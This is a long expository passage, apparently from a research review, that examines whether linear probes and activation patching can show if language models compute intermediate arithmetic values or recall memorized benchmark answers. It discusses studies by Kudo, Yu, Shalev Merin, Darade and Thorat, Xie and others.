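A standard probe reads one prompt at a time, and researchers train it on problems whose intermediate values they know. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used the simplest kind, which gives every digit d a score and picks the highest:

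score(d) = w(d) · h + b(d)

Here h is the hidden state, and the weights w(d) and the constant b(d) come from training.

Kudo and colleagues used short chains of equations, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where the model needs the sub-answer B = 5 to reach A = 6. The baker item would be "A = B − 15, B = 24 + 18; A = ?" in this format, although their problems used only single-digit values. They trained a separate probe for each token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. No equation appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing that "2 + 3" goes with 5.

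In the main experiments, the models wrote out their steps. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe read B correctly in 50.5% of problems and A in 17.9%. While the model was writing, these figures rose to 100% and 97.4%. Across nine models, the best probe accuracy for B before the written steps ranged from 28.9% to 67.4%. Kudo and colleagues treat a value as present only if a probe reads it correctly more than 90% of the time, and they conclude that the models work out both values while writing, not while reading the question.

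The preprint version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024), includes the direct-answer results in an appendix. Qwen2.5-7B answered 77.8% of problems correctly without written steps. Before its output began, the best probe recovered B in 69.1% of problems and A in 40.8%. During the output, which consists only of "A = 6", it recovered B in 79.2% and A in 80.7%. No probe result reached 90%. The team suggests that when a model fails to solve a problem, its hidden states probably do not represent the sub-answers either.

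The 90% threshold is too strict for this setting. The model answers only 77.8% of problems correctly, so a probe that perfectly read the answer the model is about to give would match the correct answer 77.8% of the time. The 80.7% reading for A is therefore about as high as we could expect, even if the answer was fully formed by then.

The 69.1% for B is hard to interpret for a different reason. In another condition in the same appendix, the model wrote only "B = 5, A = 6", and the probe read B at 69.7% before any output. Only a model that answers directly needs B, or some substitute, before it starts writing. The probe read B about equally well in both conditions, so its success does not show that the direct answers depended on an early sub-answer.

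Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, tested longer chains. In one five-step problem, the model must find A given E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5 and A = B − 1, so the running values are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. Yu kept all values between 0 and 19, recorded the hidden states at the last prompt token, and trained probes on 1,600 problems to read each running value from those states.

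Yu compared two models that answered directly. One was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary model told to give only the answer. The other was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that earlier researchers had trained to gradually stop writing out its steps. The table shows how often each was right.

| Model | Steps | Equations in order (%) | Equations reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 |
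| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 |
| Mistral, trained to drop its steps | 3 | 78.2 | 13.7 |
| Mistral, trained to drop its steps | 4 | 31.9 | 4.7 |
| Mistral, trained to drop its steps | 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

In the Mistral model, the probes found the running values in successive layers. Detection of the second value began to rise sharply at layer 20 of 32 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before it reached the last two values. In Qwen, the probes read the first value, which the question states, and the final answer, but could hardly detect the values in between. Yu suggests that Qwen may guess from rich experience without reasoning step by step.

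A missing intermediate value is not a reliable sign of recall, because Qwen's intermediate values were missing and it is very unlikely to have recalled its answers. Five values between 0 and 19 allow 3.2 million different problems of this form, and Yu generated the test problems at random. A model whose answers didn't depend on the numbers would be right about 5% of the time, but Qwen was right 65.2% of the time. Most of its correct answers must therefore depend on the numbers in the prompt, so they count as computed whether or not a probe can find the steps.

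The probes may have found so little in Qwen for several reasons. The model may not need the running values, because it could add the terms with a plus sign, 8 + 2 + 5 = 15, and subtract the sum of the rest, 5 + 1 = 6. But the order of the equations should not matter for that method, and reversing them cut Qwen's accuracy to 14.9%. The values may also have been at earlier positions, since Yu probed only the last token. Or the probes may have been too weak, because each had only about 80 training examples for each of the 20 possible values, and Yu averaged Qwen's hidden states over pairs of layers to save computing time.

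### A digit that is present but hard to read

In a preprint dated November 2026, Shalev Merin tested how much we can conclude when a probe fails. Merin first tried to use a probe to read intermediate values at the last token of the prompt, just before a direct answer. As a sanity check, the probe also had to read the last digit of the largest number in the question, which the model had certainly seen. It was right 40.8% of the time, the same score as always guessing the most common digit.

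The next experiment determined whether the digit was present in the hidden states. Shalev Merin took 77 word problems, chose a number in each and made a family of ten copies that differed only in the last digit of that number. For the baker item, the copies would start with 20, 21 and so on up to 29 rolls. Some problems supplied two families, for a total of 137. Because the copies in a family are otherwise identical, any difference between their hidden states at the end of the prompt must come from the changed digit.

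The *minimal-pair probe* first subtracts the family's average hidden state from each of its ten states. To see why this helps, suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 50.3 when the baker's number ends in 3 and 50.7 when it ends in 7, while in a problem about trains the two values are 80.3 and 80.7. A standard probe has to pick out a difference of 0.4 between the digits despite a difference of 30 between the problems. Subtracting each problem's average gives −0.2 for 3 and +0.2 for 7 in both problems, which makes the digit easy to read.

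Both probes were tested on reading the digit in problems they had not been trained on. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The ranges in the table cover several layers or, for the Ouro models, several passes through the layers.

| Model | Minimal-pair probe (%) | Standard probe (%) | Best standard-type probe after about 45,000 training questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 92–97 | 15–23 | Not tested |
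| Ouro-2.6B | 72–92 | 14–17 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75–98 | 12–14 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58–99 | 13–27 | 52 |

On average, the minimal-pair probe read the digit correctly 79% to 88% of the time in the three models other than Ouro-1.4B. The standard probe never exceeded 27%. More training data helped the standard probe, but even with 45,249 questions its best result was 52%, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. In the other layers that Shalev Merin tested, its accuracy was at most 29%.

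The digit is hard to read because it changes the hidden state very little. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten copies of a problem was only 5% to 7% of the spread between different problems. A random word in place of the digit changed the hidden state more, and the standard probe read the word much better, at 24% to 74% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

A probe trained to find 42 before a direct answer on the baker problem could fail in the same way. If it cannot read the last digit of 24, which is in the question, its failure to read 42 is weak evidence that the model never formed the subtotal, and even weaker evidence that the model recalled 27.

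This argument applies most strongly to benchmarks, where every problem has its own story. When prompts differ only in their numbers, such as "What is 247 plus 580?", a standard probe read the last digits of both numbers with 96% to 100% accuracy. Kudo and colleagues and Yu used problems closer to this uniform type. But when Shalev Merin applied the probe from Kudo and colleagues to their own task, it read one of the two numbers in B's equation with only 59% accuracy at the last prompt token, while minimal pairs read it with 100% accuracy. The 90% rule would count that number as absent.

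Shalev Merin demonstrated the difference between the two probes only for copied digits, not for computed values in a language model. In small models trained on bare equations, both probes read a computed value about equally well, but those prompts had no changing story that could obscure the value.

The minimal-pair probe cannot simply replace the standard one on benchmark items, because it needs several copies of the question to establish an average. It can show that a digit is present but cannot read the digit from a single new prompt. Subtracting just one other copy gave 65% to 90%, still much better than a standard probe.

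### Why a readable value may not be a computed one

A successful probe has a different weakness, which is that it can also read values that aren't needed to solve the problem. Shalev Merin added to the word problems an irrelevant sentence about the number of benches in a nearby park, and varied the number. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe read the last digit of that number at the end of the prompt 96% to 100% of the time. When the sentence mentioned the colour of the benches, the probe read the colour 99% to 100% of the time.

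If every token leaves a trace, the hidden states before a direct answer on the baker problem will contain traces of 24 and 18 even when the model has retrieved 27. Since the subtotal of 42 is the sum of those two numbers, a probe that has learned how they appear in the hidden states may be able to add them itself, even if the model never did.

A model can also mix its inputs in ways that let probes read many combinations of them. Just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-answer in a short chain of thought, probes could read arbitrary functions of the two numbers with 99% to 100% accuracy. These functions assigned a random label to every pair of numbers, so calculating them would not have helped the model.

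Tools that describe a hidden state in ordinary sentences would not remove this ambiguity, because a tool that could decode the question and the answer from that state might add plausible steps between them even if the model had computed none.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a clear case of readable values that the tested path did not use. They trained three small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to convert numbers to other bases. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the model had to answer directly with the digit at that position:

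answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, dividing 255 by 16 gives 15.94, which rounds down to 15, so the digit is 15. The models solved 99.83% of problems with combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training. The formula suggests three steps: calculate the power, divide, and take the remainder. Linear probes found the first two quantities at the token for D, explaining 100% of the variation in the power and 96% in the quotient.

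Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that token with the corresponding information from another problem. If the output used the quotient, the answer should have changed when the other problem had a different N or B, but it never did. When only D differed, the answer switched to the other problem's answer in 99.84% of cases. So the output positions read which digit to give from that token, but not the quotient.

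Probes could also read much of this information from the networks before training, when the weights were still random. Random mixing of the inputs can therefore make a seemingly useful intermediate value readable even in a network that has learned nothing. The patching tested only one path, so the trained models may have formed a quotient elsewhere. Darade and Thorat searched for other paths and found that N, B and D mostly moved separately to the output positions and came together there, but they did not work out how the models did the final calculation.

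### Three tests for a computed subtotal

Shalev Merin proposes tests that are harder to pass by accident. They check whether a readable subtotal is more than a copy of the inputs, whether it depends on the operation in the problem, and whether the model uses it.

A linear probe can sometimes guess the sum of two numbers even if the hidden state contains only separate traces of each. In the problems from Kudo and colleagues, for example, all values are single digits, so if the first number is 8 and the operation is addition, the sub-answer can only be 8 or 9. To measure this effect, Shalev Merin trains the same probe on a plain list of the inputs instead of the hidden state. That probe's accuracy is the *copy ceiling*, and the hidden-state probe must exceed it to count as evidence that the model has combined the numbers.

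For the baker item, researchers would vary both 24 and 18 and test whether they can predict the last digit of the subtotal more accurately from the hidden states than from a list of the two numbers. Higher accuracy from the hidden states would show that the model had combined the two numbers, but not that it had added them, since randomly mixing the numbers can also give higher accuracy than the list.

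If the model works out the subtotal that the problem needs, changing addition to subtraction should change the subtotal in its hidden states. Suppose the baker starts with 54 rolls. If she makes 18 more, she has 72, and if she burns 18, she has 36. In both versions she then sells 15. It should be easier to read 72 from the hidden states in the first version and 36 in the second. If the model merely mixes 54 and 18, both subtotals may be readable in both versions.

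Shalev Merin first removes the parts of the hidden states that the copied numbers can explain. The next step measures how much of the remaining variance each quantity explains. With V for that share, the test compares

D₊ = V(a + b) − V(a − b) in the plus version

D₋ = V(a − b) − V(a + b) in the minus version

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

A model that always favours sums would have a higher D₊ and an equally lower D₋, and the two effects would cancel in I. A pass requires that both differences are positive and that I is clearly above zero and at least 30% of N, the average share explained by the quantity that each version needs. Shalev Merin based the 30% threshold on 420 artificial sets of hidden states that contained copies and random mixtures but no true subtotal. The highest ratio of I to N among them was 19%, which Shalev Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up.

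The last test checks whether the answer depends on the subtotal by patching with the copy of the input number removed. Without that removal, a patch from the baker problem with 26 rolls into the one with 24 might change the answer because it carries the new subtotal, 44, or only because it carries a copy of the 26.

To exclude the copy, the test removes from the patch all directions that represent the copied number:

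h(new) = h + UUᵀ(h′ − h)

Here h is the hidden state for 24, h′ is the one for 26, and U contains the directions that remain for the subtotal. UUᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions.

In one test, Qwen2.5-7B wrote short chains of reasoning such as "b = 5, a = 6". A patch that included the copied digit changed the written b in 30% of pairs. Removing the copied digit from the patch lowered this to 2%. The 30% alone would have looked like evidence that the model had worked out b before it began to write.

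The correction can remove too many of the subtotal's directions, because they partly overlap with the directions for its inputs. In small models where the correction left only about a third of the subtotal's directions, the test often missed a value that the model was certainly using. A negative result is therefore useful only if the same patch has detected a value the model was using under similar conditions.

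### Checking the tests on known cases

Shalev Merin checked the patching test in cases where the model must use the value. In the short chains, patching just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote b changed the written value to the other problem's value in 61% of pairs, while patching in random directions never did. Patching the written b changed the final answer, four tokens later, in 81% of pairs. As the preprint acknowledges, both successes were almost guaranteed because the value was either the next token or already written.

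An earlier version of the plus–minus test compared probe accuracies. It failed its own check because probes could read every combination of the two numbers almost perfectly, so their accuracies barely differed. The version described above replaced it and passed on new problems in two models. It gave no false alarms on 420 new artificial sets, but one on a later group of 270. A failure on this test does not show that a value is absent, since the test was also inconclusive three tokens before the model wrote b.

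The strongest check used facts instead of arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete a sentence about the capital of the country containing a given city. To do this in two steps, the model must first identify the country, which it never writes. Shalev Merin used 1,038 cities for which the model could correctly name both the country and the capital.

Replacing only the hidden-state directions for the country at the last token of the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs, and replacing the whole hidden state did so in 85%. A simple classifier could also read the country at the end of the prompt, with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. But replacing the whole hidden state there had no effect until after layer 20, so the classifier could read the country at a position where the model did not use it.

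This result also shows that a model can use an unwritten intermediate value without calculating anything. The model recalled the country and then its capital. An intermediate value that affects the answer is evidence that the model took more than one step, but those steps may just be recalling facts.

### A weak sign of a subtotal in Ouro-1.4B

Shalev Merin then applied the tests to word problems very similar to the baker item. In one, Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13, so a model that works in order needs a subtotal of 60 to reach 47. In another version, someone takes stickers from her in the first step. Without writing out steps, Ouro-1.4B correctly answered 67% of the problems that start with addition and 77% of those that start with subtraction.

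There was no clear sign of a subtotal before the answer started. Shalev Merin then gave the model the correct tens digit and looked at the hidden state just before the units digit. On the baker problem, that would be the moment between the "2" and the "7" of 27. At this point, the hidden states did follow the operation:

| Problem version | Variance explained by a + b | Variance explained by a − b |
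|---|---|---|
| Plus | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Minus | 0.1% | 0.8% |

These figures give D₊ = 0.2 and D₋ = 0.7 percentage points, so I is 0.45 points. N is the average of 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.7 points. The ratio is about 0.64, and the preprint gives 0.63 from unrounded values. Both values are well above the threshold of 0.30.

The signal is still very small, and much of it comes from the minus problems. The tens digit depends on whether the units involve a carry or a borrow, so Shalev Merin repeated the test, accounting for both. The ratio fell only to 0.57, but the sum's advantage on the plus problems fell to 0.1 percentage points.

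No probe can rule out another explanation for a readable subtotal. In the baker problem, the subtotal, 42, equals the answer plus the last number, 27 + 15. A hidden state that contains the answer and a copy of 15 could therefore make 42 readable even if the model had retrieved the answer. The answer is certainly present just before the units digit, because Ouro-1.4B is about to write part of it.

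Patching did not settle whether the model used the subtotal. When Shalev Merin replaced the subtotal's directions after each of the first three passes through the layers, the written digit changed as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. Replacing the directions for a − b, which the plus problems do not need, changed the digit more often than replacing the subtotal's did. Replacing the directions for the answer changed it in 91% of pairs.

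A search for a running total earlier in the question also found none. In the baker problem, the model could compute 42 right after "then 18 more", before it reads how many rolls she sells. At the corresponding position in the sticker problems, the plus–minus test found no clear signal, although it would probably have detected one as strong as the later signal. Replacing the complete hidden states at the end of that sentence almost never changed the answer, while replacing the token for the second number changed it in 91% of pairs. The model apparently went back to the original number later instead of using a total stored at the end of the sentence.

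### Direct answers without a carried sub-answer

Shalev Merin's new test of the task used by Kudo and colleagues gives the most informative result for direct answers. Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of the random problems directly, compared with 77.8% in the original study. A standard probe read the sub-answer with up to 58% accuracy at the last token of the prompt and 74% just before the answer. At every position tested, the model combined the operands beyond the copy ceiling, but the plus–minus test was inconclusive.

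The patches with the copy removed were not much help, because the correction left only 35% to 54% of the sub-answer's directions. Shalev Merin therefore replaced entire hidden states, which avoids the need to find the right directions. The test used pairs of problems with the same answer but different sub-answers. A pair could look like this:

- a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1, so b = 4 and a = 6
- a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, so b = 5 and a = 6

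Suppose the model works out b when it reads the second equation and uses that value later to get the answer. Replacing the hidden states after that equation in the first problem with those from the second problem should change b from 4 to 5. The model would then calculate 2 + 5 and answer 7. Neither problem has the answer 7, so the model cannot get it by copying the other problem's answer.

Five token positions lie between the second equation and the token just before the answer. Shalev Merin replaced the hidden states at all five, after every layer, in 1,000 pairs of each type. As a check, Shalev Merin did another run that replaced only the token for the number that differed, such as the 1 and the 2 in the example. The experiment included only problems that the model had answered correctly.

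| Pairs | Hidden states replaced | Predicted answer, first number differs (%) | Predicted answer, second number differs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Five positions after the equation | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Same answer | The changed number itself | 90 | 88 |
| Different answers | Five positions after the equation | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Different answers | The changed number itself | 99.8 | 99.9 |

The first two rows show that the model took the information it needed almost entirely from the original numbers and did not carry the sub-answer forward on its own. This agrees with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion that the model has not derived the sub-answer when it finishes reading the question, although their probe could not have established it. The probe read the sub-answer with up to 58% accuracy from the hidden state at the last prompt token, but the direct answer did not use that state.

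The third row is consistent with some early work. In these pairs, the prediction is the other problem's answer, so a final answer carried over from that problem would also count. The rate of about 8% is clearly above zero but below the 10% threshold that Shalev Merin set in advance for a positive result. Most of the effect came from the equals sign just before the answer. That position may hold a weak early version of the answer, or copies of the inputs that the model combines later.

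The direct answer seems to form very late. Replacing the token of a changed number after layer 22 of 28 still affected many answers, but replacing it after layer 23 affected almost none. The experiment cannot show whether the model forms the sub-answer at the answer position in those late layers, combines all three numbers without a separate sub-answer, or looks up the result in a memorized table.

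These answers were correct and changed when the numbers changed, so they were computed in the sense that matters here. Yet patching found no sub-answer carried from one part of the prompt to another. Failing to find one on a benchmark item would therefore not show that the model had recalled its answer.

These experiments have not yet had much independent scrutiny. Shalev Merin is the only author, and the preprint covers models with at most 7 billion parameters. The new test of Kudo and colleagues' task used one of their nine models and one type of two-step problem. Merin fixed the thresholds in advance for most of the studies, but set the threshold for one of the Ouro studies after an earlier study had narrowly failed. Larger models may hold subtotals that these models do not, especially in problems too long to solve in a few late layers.

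### No comparison of memorized and fresh items

None of these studies compares signals of intermediate values on memorized and fresh items. Kudo and colleagues, Yu, Darade and Thorat, and, in the arithmetic experiments, Shalev Merin all used generated problems. The experiments with copied digits used published word problems, but they tested whether a number from the question was readable, not whether the model had worked out a subtotal. The results show how probes behave when models mostly have to compute, but not that the same signals disappear when a model recalls an answer.

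A model that recalls an answer may still compute the intermediate values. For example, a model that has stored 27 as the answer to the baker problem may also add 24 and 18 while it reads the question, just as it represents irrelevant details such as the colour of a bench. Its hidden states would then contain the subtotal, and only an intervention on that subtotal could show that the answer did not depend on it.

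Unlike most earlier tests of GSM-Symbolic, the preprint compares accuracy on published and changed problems for direct answers. After four passes through its layers, Ouro-1.4B solved 18.0% of the 100 original problems and 9.2% of 500 variants. As with the earlier GSM-Symbolic results, Shalev Merin cannot separate recall from the effect of different numbers. Shalev Merin also did not measure hidden states to show whether the 18 originals that the model solved were handled differently.

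## Models trained on known items, where the truth is known

To compare recalled answers with computed ones, researchers need items whose answers they know the model has stored. Developers of public models seldom publish their training data, so researchers usually have to infer what a model has seen from its behaviour. For this reason, He and colleagues call their contamination labels "operational" and describe their detector's output as diagnostic evidence, not proof that an item was in the training data.

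*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) shows the difficulty outside mathematics. Nine models received the first 40% of the words of real riddles, and all nine completed "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost word for word. Models that completed the text of more riddles also solved more of them (rank correlation 0.88). The paper interprets this as a sign of retrieval, but more capable models may be better at both remembering and reasoning, which would produce the same correlation.

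Researchers can avoid this guesswork by training a finished model further on problems they choose, which is called *fine-tuning*. If they draw those problems at random from a larger pool and hold the rest back, both groups will be about equally difficult and similar in style. A clear difference in how the model handles the two groups must then come from the training.

Researchers who plant problems in a model's training data know which problems it was trained on, but they have to check separately whether it stored them and whether it recalls the stored answers.

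### The same items before and after training

He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a set of problems that their detector had almost always labelled clean. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. They tried seven adapter sizes, training each for 32 passes through the problems. The detector stayed the same throughout and examined direct answers, as before. The table shows some of the results.

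| Weights in the adapter | Missing text restored exactly (%) | Flagged as contaminated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 million | 27.2 | 14.9 |
| 80 million | 52.2 | 29.7 |
| 340 million | 69.8 | 39.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 78.5 | 45.1 |

This is better evidence for the detector than the original test, in which the contaminated and clean items came from different benchmarks. Here the problems are identical in every row, so their difficulty and style cannot explain the increase.

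The experiment still lacks a control group of similar problems that the model was not trained on. After 32 passes through a set of math problems, a model may respond differently to any math problem. If the detector also flagged 45% of untrained problems, it would be responding to the fine-tuning in general rather than to the stored items.

With the largest adapter, the model restored the text of at least a third of the problems without the detector flagging them. The model may have stored answers that the detector missed, or it may have stored none. He and colleagues describe the training text as problems joined together and cut into blocks of 1,024 tokens, and do not mention answers. If it contained no answers, the rise to 45.1% shows that the detector responds to familiar questions rather than recalled answers.

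He and colleagues also do not report whether the model's answers changed after the training, so we cannot tell how many answers the model recalled or what share of those the detector caught.

The first row of the table is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the detector flagged more than 90% of the items whose missing text Llama-3.1-8B had restored exactly. In this experiment, the model restored 17.8% of the problems before fine-tuning, but the detector flagged only 2.2%. The two experiments may have hidden different amounts of text. If they didn't, the detector must be responding to something other than the model's ability to complete the question.

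### Knights and Knaves

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has the design closest to a full test, though it uses logic puzzles instead of arithmetic. The researchers trained two models on a set of puzzles, changed the puzzles slightly, and examined the hidden states of one model.

The puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight." The only consistent solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If the last word of Oliver's statement changes from "knave" to "knight", both men are knights. A program generates puzzles for two to eight people, makes changes like this one, and checks that each new puzzle has exactly one solution, different from the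 old one.

Xie and colleagues measure memorization by how often a model solves a puzzle but fails the changed version:

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles, and 540 of those 900 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.90, its consistency is 0.60, and its score is 0.90 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.36.

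A model with no memory of the puzzles will also score above zero, because it makes mistakes. If it solves each version with probability *p*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. After fine-tuning on eight-person puzzles, scores on the training puzzles reached about 0.50. Random errors alone would produce at most about half that on average, provided that the changed puzzles are about as hard as the originals.

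The score can also be high for reasons unrelated to memory. When Xie and colleagues reversed the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero, and the score for Llama 3 8B was about 0.80. They suspect that the model kept treating knights as truthful because the word "knight" suggests a good character. The score doesn't distinguish repeating the old solution from failing for another reason, so errors caused by this bias count as memorization.

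### Training on answers alone

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles and their solutions, either with or without worked steps. Most training sets had 1,000 puzzles, all with the same number of people. They then tested each model in the format it had been trained on, so the models trained without worked steps had to answer directly.

GPT-4o-mini's memorization scores were not consistently higher after training on answers alone than after training on worked steps, although a model that never sees the steps might be expected to rely more on memory. After training on only the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. A random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Llama 3 8B, also trained on answers alone, solved 87% of new three-person puzzles. Training sets of this size generally led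 to even higher accuracy when they included worked steps.

These conditions are slightly easier than answering an arithmetic problem directly, because the solution lists one person after another and the model can use the roles it has already written to work out the next one.

Planting answers can therefore also teach a model how to compute them, so a correct answer to a planted item does not show recall, even when the training text contained no steps. As training continued, Llama 3 8B failed a smaller share of the training puzzles it had solved when those puzzles were changed, yet its memorization score rose. This can happen because the score multiplies that share by the share of puzzles the model solves. If a model solves 40% of the puzzles and fails half of those after a change, its score is 0.20. If it later solves 95% and fails 40% of those, its score is 0.38.

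Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong solutions, in which they had switched at least one person's role. Llama 3 8B improved on new puzzles even when every training solution was wrong, perhaps because most solutions still had some roles right. GPT-4o-mini did not improve in that case, but it did when no more than half of the solutions were wrong.

### Reading the puzzle models

Xie and colleagues looked for signs of reasoning inside the Llama models trained on answers alone. They added a claim such as "Jacob is a knave" to the end of a puzzle and, for each layer, trained a probe on the MLP outputs for 200 true and 200 false claims. The probes distinguished true claims from false ones almost perfectly around layers 14 and 15 of 32. Probes trained on the model without fine-tuning were usually less than 90% accurate. When puzzles had more people, it took more layers for the probes to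 reach 85% accuracy.

The researchers measured the probe's near-perfect accuracy on the same 400 claims they used to train it, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Each MLP output has thousands of values, so a probe can fit 400 examples without finding a general pattern. The difference from the original model still suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model represents the puzzles. But the probe reads part of the final solution, not an intermediate step, and the researchers did not compare memorized puzzles with new ones.

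The researchers also tried to classify single puzzles. They labelled each training puzzle that a model solved as "reasoning" if the model also solved the changed version and "memorization" if it did not, then trained simple classifiers to predict the label. The table gives the probability that a classifier ranks a random pair of puzzles, one from each group, in the right order. Guessing would give 0.50. All results are for three-person puzzles.

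| Model | Training text | What the classifier used | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Answers alone | Text features | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | Answers alone | Hidden states, best layer | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Answers alone | Text features | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Worked steps | Text features | 0.79 |

The text features are the words and length of the puzzle, the worked steps, or the model's response. Hidden states did only slightly better, and part of that advantage may be luck, because 0.70 is the best result from many layers on a test set of at most 200 puzzles.

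The labels are uncertain too, even though every puzzle was in the training set. A model that computes all its answers and gets 80% of them right will fail about a fifth of the changed puzzles, and each failure will be labeled "memorization". A model that has stored a solution but can also work it out will be labeled "reasoning", even if it recalled the original answer. These errors would lower even a perfect detector's score, so 0.70 may understate how much information the hidden states contain.

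### Planted items in mathematics

Later studies used planted items in mathematics, but none of those discussed here combined changed numbers with hidden states. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 problems with worked steps from MetaMathQA, a collection derived from GSM8K and MATH, and compared the model after three and ten passes through this data. After ten passes, the perplexity of the reference solutions to the GSM8K test problems was several times as high as after three, which means the model assigned them much lower probability. Its accuracy was almost the same, because it still reached correct answers through different solutions. They call this state *over-memorization*.

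The team then altered the prompts by adding a neutral opening, and the models wrote out their steps as usual:

| Opening added to the prompt | Correct after 3 passes (%) | Correct after 10 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| "First, let's tackle this…" | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| "Today, we'll work through…" | 72.0 | 70.3 |
| "We understand the problem…" | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| "That's a great question!…" | 73.6 | 72.5 |

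On average, the additions lowered the model's score by 1.5 points after three training passes and by 4.0 points after ten. Ruan and colleagues conclude that over-memorization makes a model less robust. The effect is small given that a single score on 1,319 problems has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, but the longer-trained model did worse with all four openings.

This experiment does not test whether the model recalls answers, because the openings leave the numbers and the correct answer unchanged, and the model had not been trained on these test problems. A test of recall would change the numbers in the MetaMathQA problems that the model had been trained on ten times, and count how often the model still gave the old answers.

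Ruan and colleagues also tested whether existing *membership inference* methods could identify the training problems. These methods mostly look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability. The team used 500 problems from the training data and 500 held-back problems. After three passes, the best of four methods gave a training problem a higher score than a held-back one 65.0% of the time. After ten passes, this rose to 75.5%. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of the held-back problems, the method caught only 26.4% of the training problems.

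A more recent study had even less success. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B on just 200 problems for 10 and 20 passes. They then looked for differences between these and 200 other problems in three ways:

- They showed the model the first 40% of each problem, followed by "The final answer is:", and checked whether any of 16 responses contained the right answer.
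- They showed the full problem and asked for the answer without reasoning.
- They measured how probable the model found the correct answer.

Only the second test concerns direct answers, but Li and colleagues considered the results of both answering tests too noisy to report as evidence. The responses included word-for-word recitation, ordinary problem-solving and unfinished chains of thought, sometimes all from the same model. Training problems scored higher on the probability measures in only 51% to 65% of pairs.

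Even the 65% is not clear evidence of memory, because DeepSeek-Math-7B reached about that figure before the fine-tuning, and 20 passes hardly changed it. The training problems came from two collections, while the other 200 came from only one of them, so the measure may have picked up a difference between the sources. Drawing both groups at random from the same pool would have avoided this.

Li and colleagues conclude that current tests are not very sensitive to this kind of memorization. The models may also have stored less than the researchers intended. At 32 problems per training step, 20 passes amount to only about 125 weight updates, and many of the worked solutions were thousands of tokens long. Ruan and colleagues found that with a very low learning rate, which makes each update small, a model still solved less than 70% of its training problems after ten passes. Researchers should therefore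 confirm that a model has stored the planted answers before using them to judge a detector.

### An experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have trained a language model on word problems paired only with their answers and then looked for intermediate values in its hidden states. The closest studies use simpler setups. For example, Shalev Merin trained small transformers from scratch to check the patching test.

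Such an experiment would need many new word problems from the same templates, split at random into two halves. One copy of a model would train on the first half and another copy on the second, with only the question and final answer in the training text. Both copies would get the same amount of training. Each problem would appear in one copy's training text and be new to the other copy, so differences in difficulty could not explain the results. The researchers could then test whether each copy's direct answer depends on the subtotal, which is 42 in the baker problem.

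They would also need to know which planted answers the model recalls. They could find out by planting a few wrong answers. Suppose the training text gives the answer to the baker problem as 31 instead of the correct 27. If the model later answers 31, it has almost certainly recalled it, and if it answers 27, it has probably computed it. Only a small share of the planted answers could be wrong, because too many wrong answers could damage the model's ability to compute, as they may have done in GPT-4o-mini.

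Results from models trained on known items might not apply fully to public benchmarks. A model trained on a problem dozens of times at the end of its training may store it differently from one whose training data contained a few copies among trillions of words. A memorized wrong answer may also leave different traces from a memorized correct one, since the model has to override the result it would otherwise compute.

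## Combining changed numbers and internal probes on the same item

On a public benchmark, researchers have not planted the answers themselves, so they must infer whether the model recalled them. Changing the numbers is not enough to establish this. If a model answers 27 to the baker problem and 29 when the baker starts with 26 rolls, it probably computed the 29. But it may still have recalled the 27, because a model that has stored an answer may also be able to add and subtract.

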